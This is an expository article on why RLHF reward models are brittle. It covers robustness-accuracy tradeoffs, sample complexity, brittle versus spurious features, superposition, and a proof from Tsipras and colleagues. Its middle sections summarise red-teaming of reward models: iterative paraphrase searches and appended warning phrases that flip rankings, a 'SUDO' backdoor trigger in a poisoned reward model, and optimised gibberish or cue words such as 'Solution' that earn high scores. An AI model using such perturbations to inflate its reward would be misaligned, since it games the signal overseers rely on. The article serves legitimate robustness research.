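# Robustness-accuracy tradeoffs and robust sample complexity in reward models trained on human preferences

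## Reward models, human comparisons and the argument for inevitable brittleness

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score for how good it is. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a language model such as a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The scores replace human grading because people cannot grade millions of outputs, so they are useful only as far as they track what people would have preferred. Researchers have found many failures in which rewording a response without changing its meaning changes which of two responses the reward model scores higher.

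An older literature on adversarial examples, mostly about images, seems to explain why. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to resist such alterations can take far more data than ordinary learning. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that resistance can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. The argument that reward models are bound to be brittle combines these results with the fact that human preference data are expensive and noisy. It rests on four separate claims, any of which could be false.

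### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the "policy", so that its outputs score well on the reward model.

Preference data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response the annotator preferred. In one item from *reWordBench*, a test of reward models by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Presumably the first is better because it names only two animals, as the prompt asked. But the label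 doesn't include a reason, and a preference for shorter responses would explain it equally well.

To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

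$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{where } z = r_i - r_j \text{ and } \sigma \text{ is the logistic function.}$$

The probability that a judge prefers one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. At a gap of 0, the judge is equally likely to prefer either item. The judge prefers the higher-scoring item about 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and about 95% of the time at a gap of 3.

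Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss on one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows, but it never reaches zero. So on any single comparison, the model can always reduce the loss further by using one more property that separates the chosen response from the rejected one, whatever that property is.

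Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They then train it on the comparisons, most often for a single pass, because further passes tend to overfit. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model had learned from ordinary text, which matters for the last of the four claims.

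*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry reward model is the binary logit model that economists fit to choices, and that it approximates human preferences. Nobody observes a true reward, so the fitted score can't be checked against one. When annotators disagree, the score pools their judgments in a way that depends partly on how developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose.

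Human comparisons are also expensive to collect. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and calls such data "high-noise and low-bias". "Low-bias" here is relative to labels from AI models, and the same book lists several biases in human labels, including preferences for flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting.

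Once the reward model exists, the policy trains against it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{with solution } \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL term penalizes drift from that model, with $\tau$ setting the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives two responses the same probability and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The ideal policy produces that response 2.7 times as often as the other when $\tau = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\tau = 0.1$. The effect is the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a scoring mistake, which is why brittleness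 in a reward model worries people more than brittleness in, say, a spam filter.

### Standard error and robust error

A simple image classifier illustrates the two kinds of error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a logistic model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s by the sign of a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction most favored the wrong answer. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits after changes of this size.

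The collapse occurs because hundreds of small pixel changes add up to a large change in the weighted sum. If the weights are $w$, shifting each pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the sum by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, or $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This amount grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\varepsilon$.

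Schmidt and colleagues give the definitions in general form. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$,

$$\text{standard error} = P\big[f(x)\neq y\big], \qquad \text{robust error} = P\big[\exists\, x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq y\big].$$

The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the adversary may use, all of which should keep the label $y$. Standard and robust accuracy are each one minus the corresponding error. If $B(x)$ includes $x$ itself, robust error is at least as high as standard error. The digit model has a standard error of 1.6% and a robust error of 99%.

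Carrying this over to reward models takes only a change of notation. A reward model errs on a comparison when the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one, so

$$\text{standard error} = P\big[r(x,y_c)\le r(x,y_r)\big],$$

$$\text{robust error} = P\big[\exists\,(x',y_c',y_r')\in B(x,y_c,y_r):\; r(x',y_c')\le r(x',y_r')\big].$$

Deciding what belongs in $B$ is the hard part. For images, researchers usually require that no pixel change by more than $\varepsilon$. Text has no comparable measure, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Researchers therefore rely on human judgment. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) allows a change only if the responses keep their substance and people would still prefer the same one. Wu and colleagues likewise look mainly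 at the ranking, since wrapping both responses in quotation marks might reasonably lower both scores but should not swap their order.

In the mathematics items of a popular benchmark, the correct solution always presents its final answer in a typeset box, and the incorrect solution always presents it under a heading that reads "Answer". In one test by Wu and colleagues, swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

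Other proposed perturbations are more debatable. One kind of test in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* appends a warning to the better response that it may be harmful or misleading, and an assurance to the worse one that it is helpful and safe. A reader who took the warning seriously might well change their preference too, in which case the reward model would not have made a mistake. The word-level attacks in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoid part of this problem. They edit only the rejected response and count as successful when it outscores the chosen one, and garbling a bad answer seldom makes it good. Any figure for a reward model's robust error depends on choices like these.

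The standard way to lower robust error is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum, which ordinary training lacks, gives each training step two parts. The algorithm first searches the allowed changes $S$ for the one that raises the loss most on the current example, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on that altered example. For images, the search follows the gradient of the loss upward in small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

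For the digit model no search is necessary, because the worst change is known in advance. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and an offset $b$, the adversarial loss is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b))\big).$$

Each unit of weight now carries a penalty of $\varepsilon$, so giving a pixel weight helps only if its evidence outweighs what the adversary can remove. A reward model can be trained the same way, with the comparison loss in place of $L$. Because words are discrete, researchers either swap words or perturb the vectors that represent them inside the model. In both cases, low adversarial loss protects against changes in $S$ but doesn't guarantee protection against changes outside it.

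### Four premises and a conclusion

With these terms in place, the argument for inevitable brittleness runs as follows.

1. Preference data contain brittle predictive features: properties that predict the label on ordinary comparisons, but whose prediction an allowed change can reverse.
2. Giving these features up costs accuracy, so training that maximises accuracy keeps them.
3. Learning to do without them takes more clean comparisons than exist.
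4. Nothing except the comparisons can supply what is missing.

Therefore reward models will inevitably rely on brittle features.

Premise 1 is a claim about data, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the flips it reports to brittle features of this kind. Premise 2 is a claim about both data and training, namely that brittle features carry information that sturdier features lack and that training will lead the model to use it. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is the natural support for Premise 2, since they construct a task in which very high accuracy is impossible without brittle features.

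Premise 3 draws on Schmidt and colleagues, and on Wu and colleagues' observation that reward models usually have small training sets because human judgment is costly. It includes the word "clean" because each noisy label carries less information. The word "exist" refers to a budget limit rather than a fundamental one. At Lambert's prices, a million comparisons would cost from one million to over ten million dollars, which is a lot for a university group.

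Premise 4 is that nothing else can make up for a shortage of human comparisons. Without it, the shortage would show only that comparisons are not enough on their own. Reward models start from language models trained on a great deal of text. Developers can also buy labels from an AI model for less than a cent each, by Lambert's estimate, and specify by hand that a paraphrase should not change a score. The argument holds only if all of these are insufficient.

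Premises 2 and 3 describe different obstacles, though they are easy to confuse. If brittle features carry information found nowhere else in the input, dropping them reduces accuracy even with unlimited data. If the obstacle is instead a scarcity of data, enough good comparisons would remove it.

### Three strengths of "inevitably"

The conclusion also changes a great deal with the reading of one adverb.

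On the strongest reading, inevitable brittleness means that no learning procedure could produce a reward model with low robust error from the available comparisons. Schmidt and colleagues prove a statement of this form for their own setting. Their bound covers any function that maps training samples to a classifier, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it. But the bound applies only below a certain number of samples. With enough data in the same setting, simply averaging the examples produces a robust classifier.

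A different reading is that brittleness is inevitable *for ordinary training at any data size*. Ordinary training means minimising the logistic loss on the comparisons as annotators labelled them, with no adversary. Tsipras and colleagues use the word "inevitably" in a related sense. In their task, a classifier with very high standard accuracy must have almost no robust accuracy, even with infinite data. Adversarial training on the same task does find a robust classifier, but with lower standard accuracy. Brittleness can therefore be inevitable for ordinary training but not for every learner, and the averaging result of Schmidt and colleagues shows that the reverse can also happen.

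The most modest reading, a forecast about current practice, is that brittleness is inevitable for ordinary training at present data sizes. It follows from the claim about ordinary training at any data size, and also from the claim about every learner if today's datasets fall below the relevant threshold, but it implies neither claim. Tests of existing, conventionally trained reward models bear directly on this reading, but even very poor results cannot establish the other two.

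The practical advice depends on which claim is true. If only the modest claim is true, a developer might fix the brittleness by buying more comparisons. If ordinary training fails at any data size, buying more will not help unless the training objective also changes. If no learner can succeed with the comparisons available, a new objective will not help by itself, and the developer needs more information.

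## What makes a predictive feature brittle

Premise 1 requires features that are both predictive and brittle. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to measure both properties in images, and its definitions need little change to fit comparisons.

### Usefulness with and without an adversary

A feature, for Ilyas and colleagues, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph looks. They shift and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm 1$, they call the feature $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

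$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

and $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label. Its robust usefulness is that correlation after an adversary has altered every input, within the allowed set $\Delta(x)$, to push the feature as far as possible toward the wrong label. A feature is brittle if its usefulness is clearly above zero but its robust usefulness is below zero.

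For comparisons, the natural quantity is the difference between the two responses. Let $g(x,y)$ be any number computed from a prompt and a response, such as a word count. Then

$$\text{usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y_c)-g(x,y_r)\big],$$

$$\text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{(x',y_c',y_r')\in B}\; g(x',y_c')-g(x',y_r')\Big],$$

with both divided by the root-mean-square difference on unaltered comparisons so that units don't matter. Anything the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out.

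Suppose $g$ is 1 when a response ends with an offer of further help and 0 otherwise. In 30% of comparisons only the chosen response has the offer, in 10% only the rejected one does, and in the other 60% both or neither do. The average difference is 0.2 and the root-mean-square difference is 0.63, so the usefulness is 0.32. If the adversary can delete the offer from the chosen response and add it to the rejected one, every difference becomes −1 and the robust usefulness is −1.58, so $g$ is a brittle feature.

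Ordinary training responds only to a feature's usefulness. If a reward model is a weighted sum of scaled features and all weights start at zero, the first gradient step on the comparison loss raises each weight by the step size times half the feature's usefulness. The offer-of-help feature therefore gains as much weight as a sturdy feature with the same usefulness, 0.32.

A feature can meet the definition of brittle, though, even when the part an adversary changes doesn't predict preferences. One example is the average of a robust measure of how well a response answers the question and the number of commas, which predicts nothing but can change a lot with an edit. The average still correlates with the label, and adding or removing commas can reverse that correlation. Yet a model could ignore the commas without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with noticing that their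 definition admits such mixtures. Premise 1 supports the argument only if the part of the feature that the adversary changes itself predicts preferences, and only an experiment can establish that.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues ran such an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class at random for each training image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called the image a cat, and then labeled it "cat". To a person, the result looks like a dog with the wrong label. They trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

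The classifier labeled 63.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. Because the new classes in its training data were random, the visible object, such as a dog, was almost useless for predicting the label. The classifier had to learn from the small pixel changes, and what it learned also worked on the unaltered photographs.

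A harder version assigned the new class by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. The visible features predicted the training labels well but indicated the wrong class on the test images, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the random version reached 87.9% and the fixed-rule version 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. Goh found that the pixel changes in the random version also carried a small amount of sturdy information, which could account for some of its accuracy. This is much less likely to explain the fixed-rule version's accuracy, because the sturdy features there indicate the wrong class on the test images.

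In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy. They concluded that brittleness comes at least partly from the data.

Nobody seems to have published the relabeling experiment for a reward model, though it would be straightforward to design. For each comparison, a researcher would pick one of the two responses by a coin flip, reword both without changing their meaning until an existing reward model scored the picked one higher, and label that one as preferred. The coin flip would remove the link between real quality and the label. The researcher would then train a new reward model on only these comparisons and test it on ordinary human ones. Accuracy well above 50% would mean that the wording changes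 that fool reward models also carry information about human preferences. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that they exploit quirks of one trained model.

The closest published work addresses other questions. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes retraining a reward model on failures found by search, which tests whether the failures can be repaired, not whether the features behind them were useful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, studied classifiers for movie reviews and news articles. They limited how much information about the text could pass through the model, to filter out features that are predictive but easy to manipulate. Robust accuracy rose considerably and standard accuracy hardly fell. If the filter removed what they intended, text contains brittle features, but those features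 add little accuracy beyond what robust features provide. This would support premise 1 but make premise 2 harder to defend.

### Brittle features and spurious features

People often cite a reward model's preference for long answers as evidence that it relies on brittle features. Length is better described as a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label without being part of what makes a response good. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what people value, whereas whether it is brittle depends on what the adversary may change. The two properties can occur separately or together:

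| | Hard to reverse with a small edit that keeps the meaning | Easy to reverse with such an edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of what makes a response good** | Whether the answer to a math problem is correct | Whether a response admits doubt, as measured by counting words like "perhaps" |
| **Not part of it (spurious)** | Length | Opening with a stock word such as "Solution" |

The perturbation set excludes changing a 7 to an 8 in a math answer because that edit, though tiny, can change which response is better. The entry about doubt is the least clear-cut. Admitting doubt is a real merit, but a model that detects it by counting particular words can miss it after a synonym swap, in which case the brittleness comes from how the model measures the merit.

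Whether length is a brittle feature depends on the size of the allowed edits. If chosen responses are on average 40 words longer than rejected ones and the adversary may add or remove at most five words per response, the average gap is still 30 words after the worst edit. If the adversary may paraphrase freely and cut responses in half, length becomes brittle.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) summarizes earlier evidence on both spurious entries in the table. Several groups found that reward models favor overly long responses regardless of quality. Others found that adding "Solution", or even a single colon, can earn a high score from a language model acting as a judge. Such a judge differs from a reward model trained on comparisons, but the cue is the type that fits in the lower right of the table.

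Results about adversarial robustness can fail badly for natural distributional robustness. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved that adversarial training can make a linear model rely more on spurious features. In their setting, an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can increase the size of the model's error by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, where $\theta$ is the weight vector and the norm depends on how the budget is measured.

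If a spurious feature is an exact copy of a genuine one in the training data, putting a weight of 1 on the genuine feature gives the same predictions as putting ½ on each. When the overall (Euclidean) size of the adversary's change is limited to $\varepsilon$, the adversary can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon$ if all the weight is on one feature, but by only about $0.71\varepsilon$ if the weight is split, because it has to divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore leads to splitting the weight. When the change to each feature is limited separately, the shift is $\varepsilon$ either way. Moayeri and colleagues found that under this kind of limit, adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features only when they vary on a larger scale than the genuine ones and are therefore harder to disturb.

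They then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that these models relied more on backgrounds, such as the water behind a bird, than ordinarily trained ones did. Similarly, a reward model trained to resist small rewordings might rely more on length, which such rewordings barely change. And a reward model whose length preference has been removed could still reverse its ranking after a synonym swap. Evidence of a length preference therefore lends little support to premise 1 unless the perturbation set allows large changes in length. Later sections discuss the separate problem of how comparisons teach spurious features.

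### A search for flips in four reward models

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* is the most direct attempt to find brittle features inside reward models. It covers two Skywork models that rank near the top of public benchmarks, a safety-trained model called Beaver-7B, and a model that other researchers poisoned during training. Its comparisons come from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's human preference data and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers.

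The researchers altered comparisons in three ways, always starting from ones that the reward model had ranked correctly:

- **Paraphrase.** They used the gradient of the score to find the five most influential word fragments in each response, asked GPT-4o to reword the text at those places without changing its meaning, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds until the ranking flipped.
- **Added phrases.** They tried up to five versions of the appended warning and assurance described earlier.
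- **Backdoor trigger.** They inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt. This applied only to the poisoned model, whose training data had taught it to reverse its preferences on seeing that word.

On the human preference data, the paraphrase search flipped 41.0% of the comparisons that the Llama-based Skywork model had initially ranked correctly. It flipped 37.8% for the other Skywork model, 53.2% for Beaver and 30.7% for the poisoned model. The Llama-based model's standard accuracy was 61.9%, so its robust accuracy against such paraphrases is at most 36.5%, provided GPT-4o preserved the meaning each time.

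These are success rates for a persistent search that stops at the first flip, and an ordinary paraphrase might flip the ranking far less often. The later experiments on detection and correction used only altered comparisons for which the search had succeeded, so they show that flips exist and what accompanies them inside the model, but they don't measure how common flips are in normal use.

The TruthfulQA results need more caution. Before any alteration, the Llama-based model matched only 28.4% of the labels, well below the 50% expected by chance. Either the model usually prefers false answers or many of the labels, which came from an automatic similarity score, are wrong.

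#### Detecting the flips

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the reward models' internal activations to look for the features behind the flips. A sparse autoencoder converts a dense list of activations into a much longer one, here 16,384 numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each number stands for one recognizable concept. For each comparison, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the two responses' values for each number. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to distinguish altered comparisons from unaltered ones.

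On the Llama-based Skywork model, the classifier using sparse features was right 94.6% of the time for paraphrases of the human preference data. An identical classifier using raw activations was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance. The other three models gave similar results, with 92.1% to 94.9% for sparse features and 51.4% to 56.1% for raw activations. Added phrases were easier than paraphrases to detect from raw activations, at 68.9% to 78.8%, but sparse features still did much better.

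These results don't establish the paper's claim that brittle predictive features cause the flips. The classifier compared paraphrases that flipped the ranking with original text, but never with paraphrases that preserved the ranking, so it could have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, which suggests that it partly did, though 72.5% is still well above the 53.5% for raw activations.

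Another gap in the measurement is that an absolute difference shows how far apart two responses are on a feature but not which one has more of it. A feature can differ greatly between responses and still be higher in the chosen one only half the time, which gives it a usefulness of zero. The study's formal definition of an unstable feature also depends only on how much the absolute difference shifts under an alteration. The experiments therefore measure whether features are brittle but assume the other part of premise 1, that they are predictive.

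#### Correcting the flips

The researchers also tried to repair the rankings without retraining the reward models. Feature steering suppresses the 200 sparse features that the alterations raise most. Residual correction uses all the sparse features to compute a small learned adjustment to each score. Its training objective rewards restoring the correct order on altered comparisons and penalizes any adjustment on unaltered ones. For comparison, the researchers also steered the raw activations.

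Results for the Llama-based Skywork model on the human preference data, as percentages of comparisons ranked correctly, were:

| Correction | Alteration | Unaltered | Altered | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Either | 100 | 0 | 87.0 |
| Raw steering | Paraphrase | 93.2 | 8.0 | 87.0 |
| Raw steering | Added phrases | 86.5 | 10.3 | 85.1 |
| Feature steering | Paraphrase | 85.8 | 29.5 | 81.4 |
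| Feature steering | Added phrases | 83.9 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
| Residual correction | Paraphrase | 93.8 | 20.5 | 87.1 |
| Residual correction | Added phrases | 96.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |

The scores of 100 and 0 in the top row result from how the researchers selected the comparisons. RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark covering six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, is used to check whether a correction worsens the model's performance elsewhere.

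Residual correction repaired most ranking flips caused by added phrases with little downside, including at least 92% of them on the other three models. It was much less effective against paraphrases, restoring 33.3% of the flipped rankings on the smaller Skywork model, 65.3% on Beaver and 26.6% on the poisoned model. Feature steering restored 44.0% on the smaller Skywork model but reduced that model's RewardBench 2 score from 83.0% to 59.6%.

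In a control experiment on the poisoned model, the researchers suppressed 200 random features instead of the 200 that the alterations had raised most. For the backdoor trigger, suppressing the random features restored 14.1% of rankings, compared with 95.1% for the selected ones. For added phrases, the figures were 27.0% and 50.4%. For paraphrases, they were nearly the same, at 34.8% and 35.4%.

The method can thus isolate the features behind a planted trigger and, to some extent, those behind a stock phrase, but it has not isolated those behind paraphrase flips. Paraphrase flips matter most for premise 1, because a paraphrase is the clearest case of a change that should not affect a preference.

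### Rival accounts of adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that useful features explain all adversarial examples. They note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier can learn nothing that carries over to normal images. Other researchers go further and dispute either how useful the features are or whether features in the data are the main cause of adversarial examples.

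In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether brittle features help with anything besides predicting labels. They made one set of images that kept mainly brittle features and another that kept mainly sturdy ones. They trained networks on each set by four methods, only one of which used labels. The other three trained networks on tasks such as filling in hidden patches of an image or removing noise from it. They then used a simple classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes, relative to one trained on the original images.

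On CIFAR-10, sturdy features kept at least 79.1% of normal performance under every method, while brittle features kept as little as 30.7%. On a second dataset, the lowest figures were 67.2% for sturdy features and 13.4% for brittle ones. Li and colleagues concluded that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the sturdy images had little robustness against a stronger attack, which weakens the companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

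This criticism doesn't refute Premise 1, which requires only that brittle features predict preference labels, because training on comparisons is training on labels. But if the image results carry over, the language model that a reward model is built from would supply mostly sturdy features, and the brittle ones would enter when developers fit the comparisons. Premise 4, that nothing besides comparisons can help, would then look weaker.

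A different account locates the problem in how networks store information. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Reading off one concept then picks up a little of the others:

$$\text{reading of concept } j = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j),$$

where $a_i$ is how active concept $i$ is and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. On normal inputs few concepts are active, so the sum stays small. But if 100 other concepts each overlap with concept $j$ by 0.1, an adversary who activates each of them by 0.1 raises the reading by 1, although concept $j$ is no more present than before.

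*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in a small artificial network, though its authors hesitated to extend the claim to real networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attacks on small networks using only the overlaps between concepts, and the attacks they found by search pointed in nearly the same directions as predicted. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep all its concepts separate, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. They found similar patterns in image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but did not show that it is necessary.

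Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They found that adversarial training reduces superposition in small networks and, by an indirect measure, in a standard image classifier. They could not vary superposition directly in the real classifier to test whether robustness changed as a result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also cautions that a formula for the best attack does not by itself identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

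If superposition is the main cause, reward models would be brittle even if premise 1 were false. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network encodes it. The final layer of a reward model computes the score along a single direction, in a space that probably holds far more concepts than dimensions. An irrelevant concept that overlaps with that direction would change the score even if it had never predicted a label in the comparisons. Removing brittle features from the data would not necessarily help, and making the model more robust would reduce its storage capacity.

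Gorton and Lewis also argue that the pixel changes in the relabeling experiment activate interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on their own. A network that learns from the changes would then also learn something about normal images. So even if a relabeling experiment succeeded on reward models, the brittleness might not have come from the data.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric account of brittleness based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class span about 20. Every possible image is close to a set that large, so a small change can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but this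 is a correlation, and the smaller sets could be a result of robustness.

Most images in such a set are unlike anything in the training data, so brittle features in the data did not necessarily create it. Reward models may have a parallel failure. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used optimization to find gibberish that scored above good answers, while random gibberish scored very low. This failure does not require a feature that predicts human preferences on ordinary comparisons. It also falls outside premise 1, since replacing a response with gibberish does not preserve its meaning.

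## When robustness costs accuracy

Premise 2 is that a model loses accuracy if it gives up brittle features. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial task they designed. Their short proof shows which properties of a task make the loss unavoidable.

### A task that forces a choice

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

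All the features are independent given the label. Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.04$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A weak feature has a mean of +0.04 or −0.04, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.6% of the time.

Averaging makes the weak features far more useful. The average of all 10,000 still has a mean of ±0.04, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is four standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.997% of the time.

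An adversary who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta=0.08$ cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. The shift is also small next to a weak feature's normal variation. But shifting every weak feature by 0.08 toward the wrong label moves the average from +0.04 to −0.04, or the reverse, and the average's sign then matches the label only 0.003% of the time.

A classifier could also mix the two strategies, following the strong feature with some fixed probability and the average otherwise:

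| Probability of following the strong feature | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 99.0% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. The theorem shows that no classifier can achieve a better tradeoff, even if it combines evidence in a more sophisticated way than flipping a coin.

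### The proof

Take any classifier. Let $a$ be its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $b$ its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees, averaging over the two labels in both cases. Then

$$\text{standard error}=pa+(1-p)b.$$

Suppose the adversary shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ away from the correct label. The weak features of an input labeled $y$ then have the same distribution as those of an unperturbed input labeled $-y$.

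1. With probability $p$, the strong feature agrees with the label. After the attack, the strong feature points to $y$ and the weak ones point to $-y$. The classifier can't distinguish this from an unaltered input with label $-y$ and a misleading strong feature. On those inputs it answers $-y$ except in a fraction $b$ of cases, so under attack it gives the correct answer, $y$, with probability $b$.
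2. With probability $1-p$, the strong feature disagrees with the label. After the attack, everything points to $-y$. This looks like an unaltered input with label $-y$ and a strong feature that agrees, so the classifier answers $y$ with probability $a$.

Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $pb+(1-p)a$. To compare this with the standard error, multiply the standard error by $p/(1-p)$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa+(1-p)b\big)=\frac{p^2}{1-p}\,a+pb\;\ge\;(1-p)a+pb.$$

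The inequality holds because $p$ is at least ½, which makes $p^2/(1-p)$ at least as large as $1-p$. So a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof uses only one attack, and a stronger one could only lower robust accuracy further. The coin-flipping classifier in the table nearly reaches the bound, so no proof could tighten it much.

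### What the proof needs

Nothing in the proof refers to the training data, the size of the model or the learning algorithm, so changing these cannot get around the bound. The proof does rely on several facts about the task:

- The strong feature makes mistakes. If it were right 99% of the time instead of 95%, the bound for a classifier with 99% standard accuracy would be 99%, which rules out nothing.
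- The weak features carry information that the strong one lacks, and no other robust feature carries it. A second strong feature with its own independent errors would weaken the bound.
- The adversary is strong enough. If it could shift each feature by only 0.02, the average would still be two standard deviations on the correct side after the attack. Its robust accuracy would be 97.7%, so the brittle features would beat the strong one both with and without an adversary.
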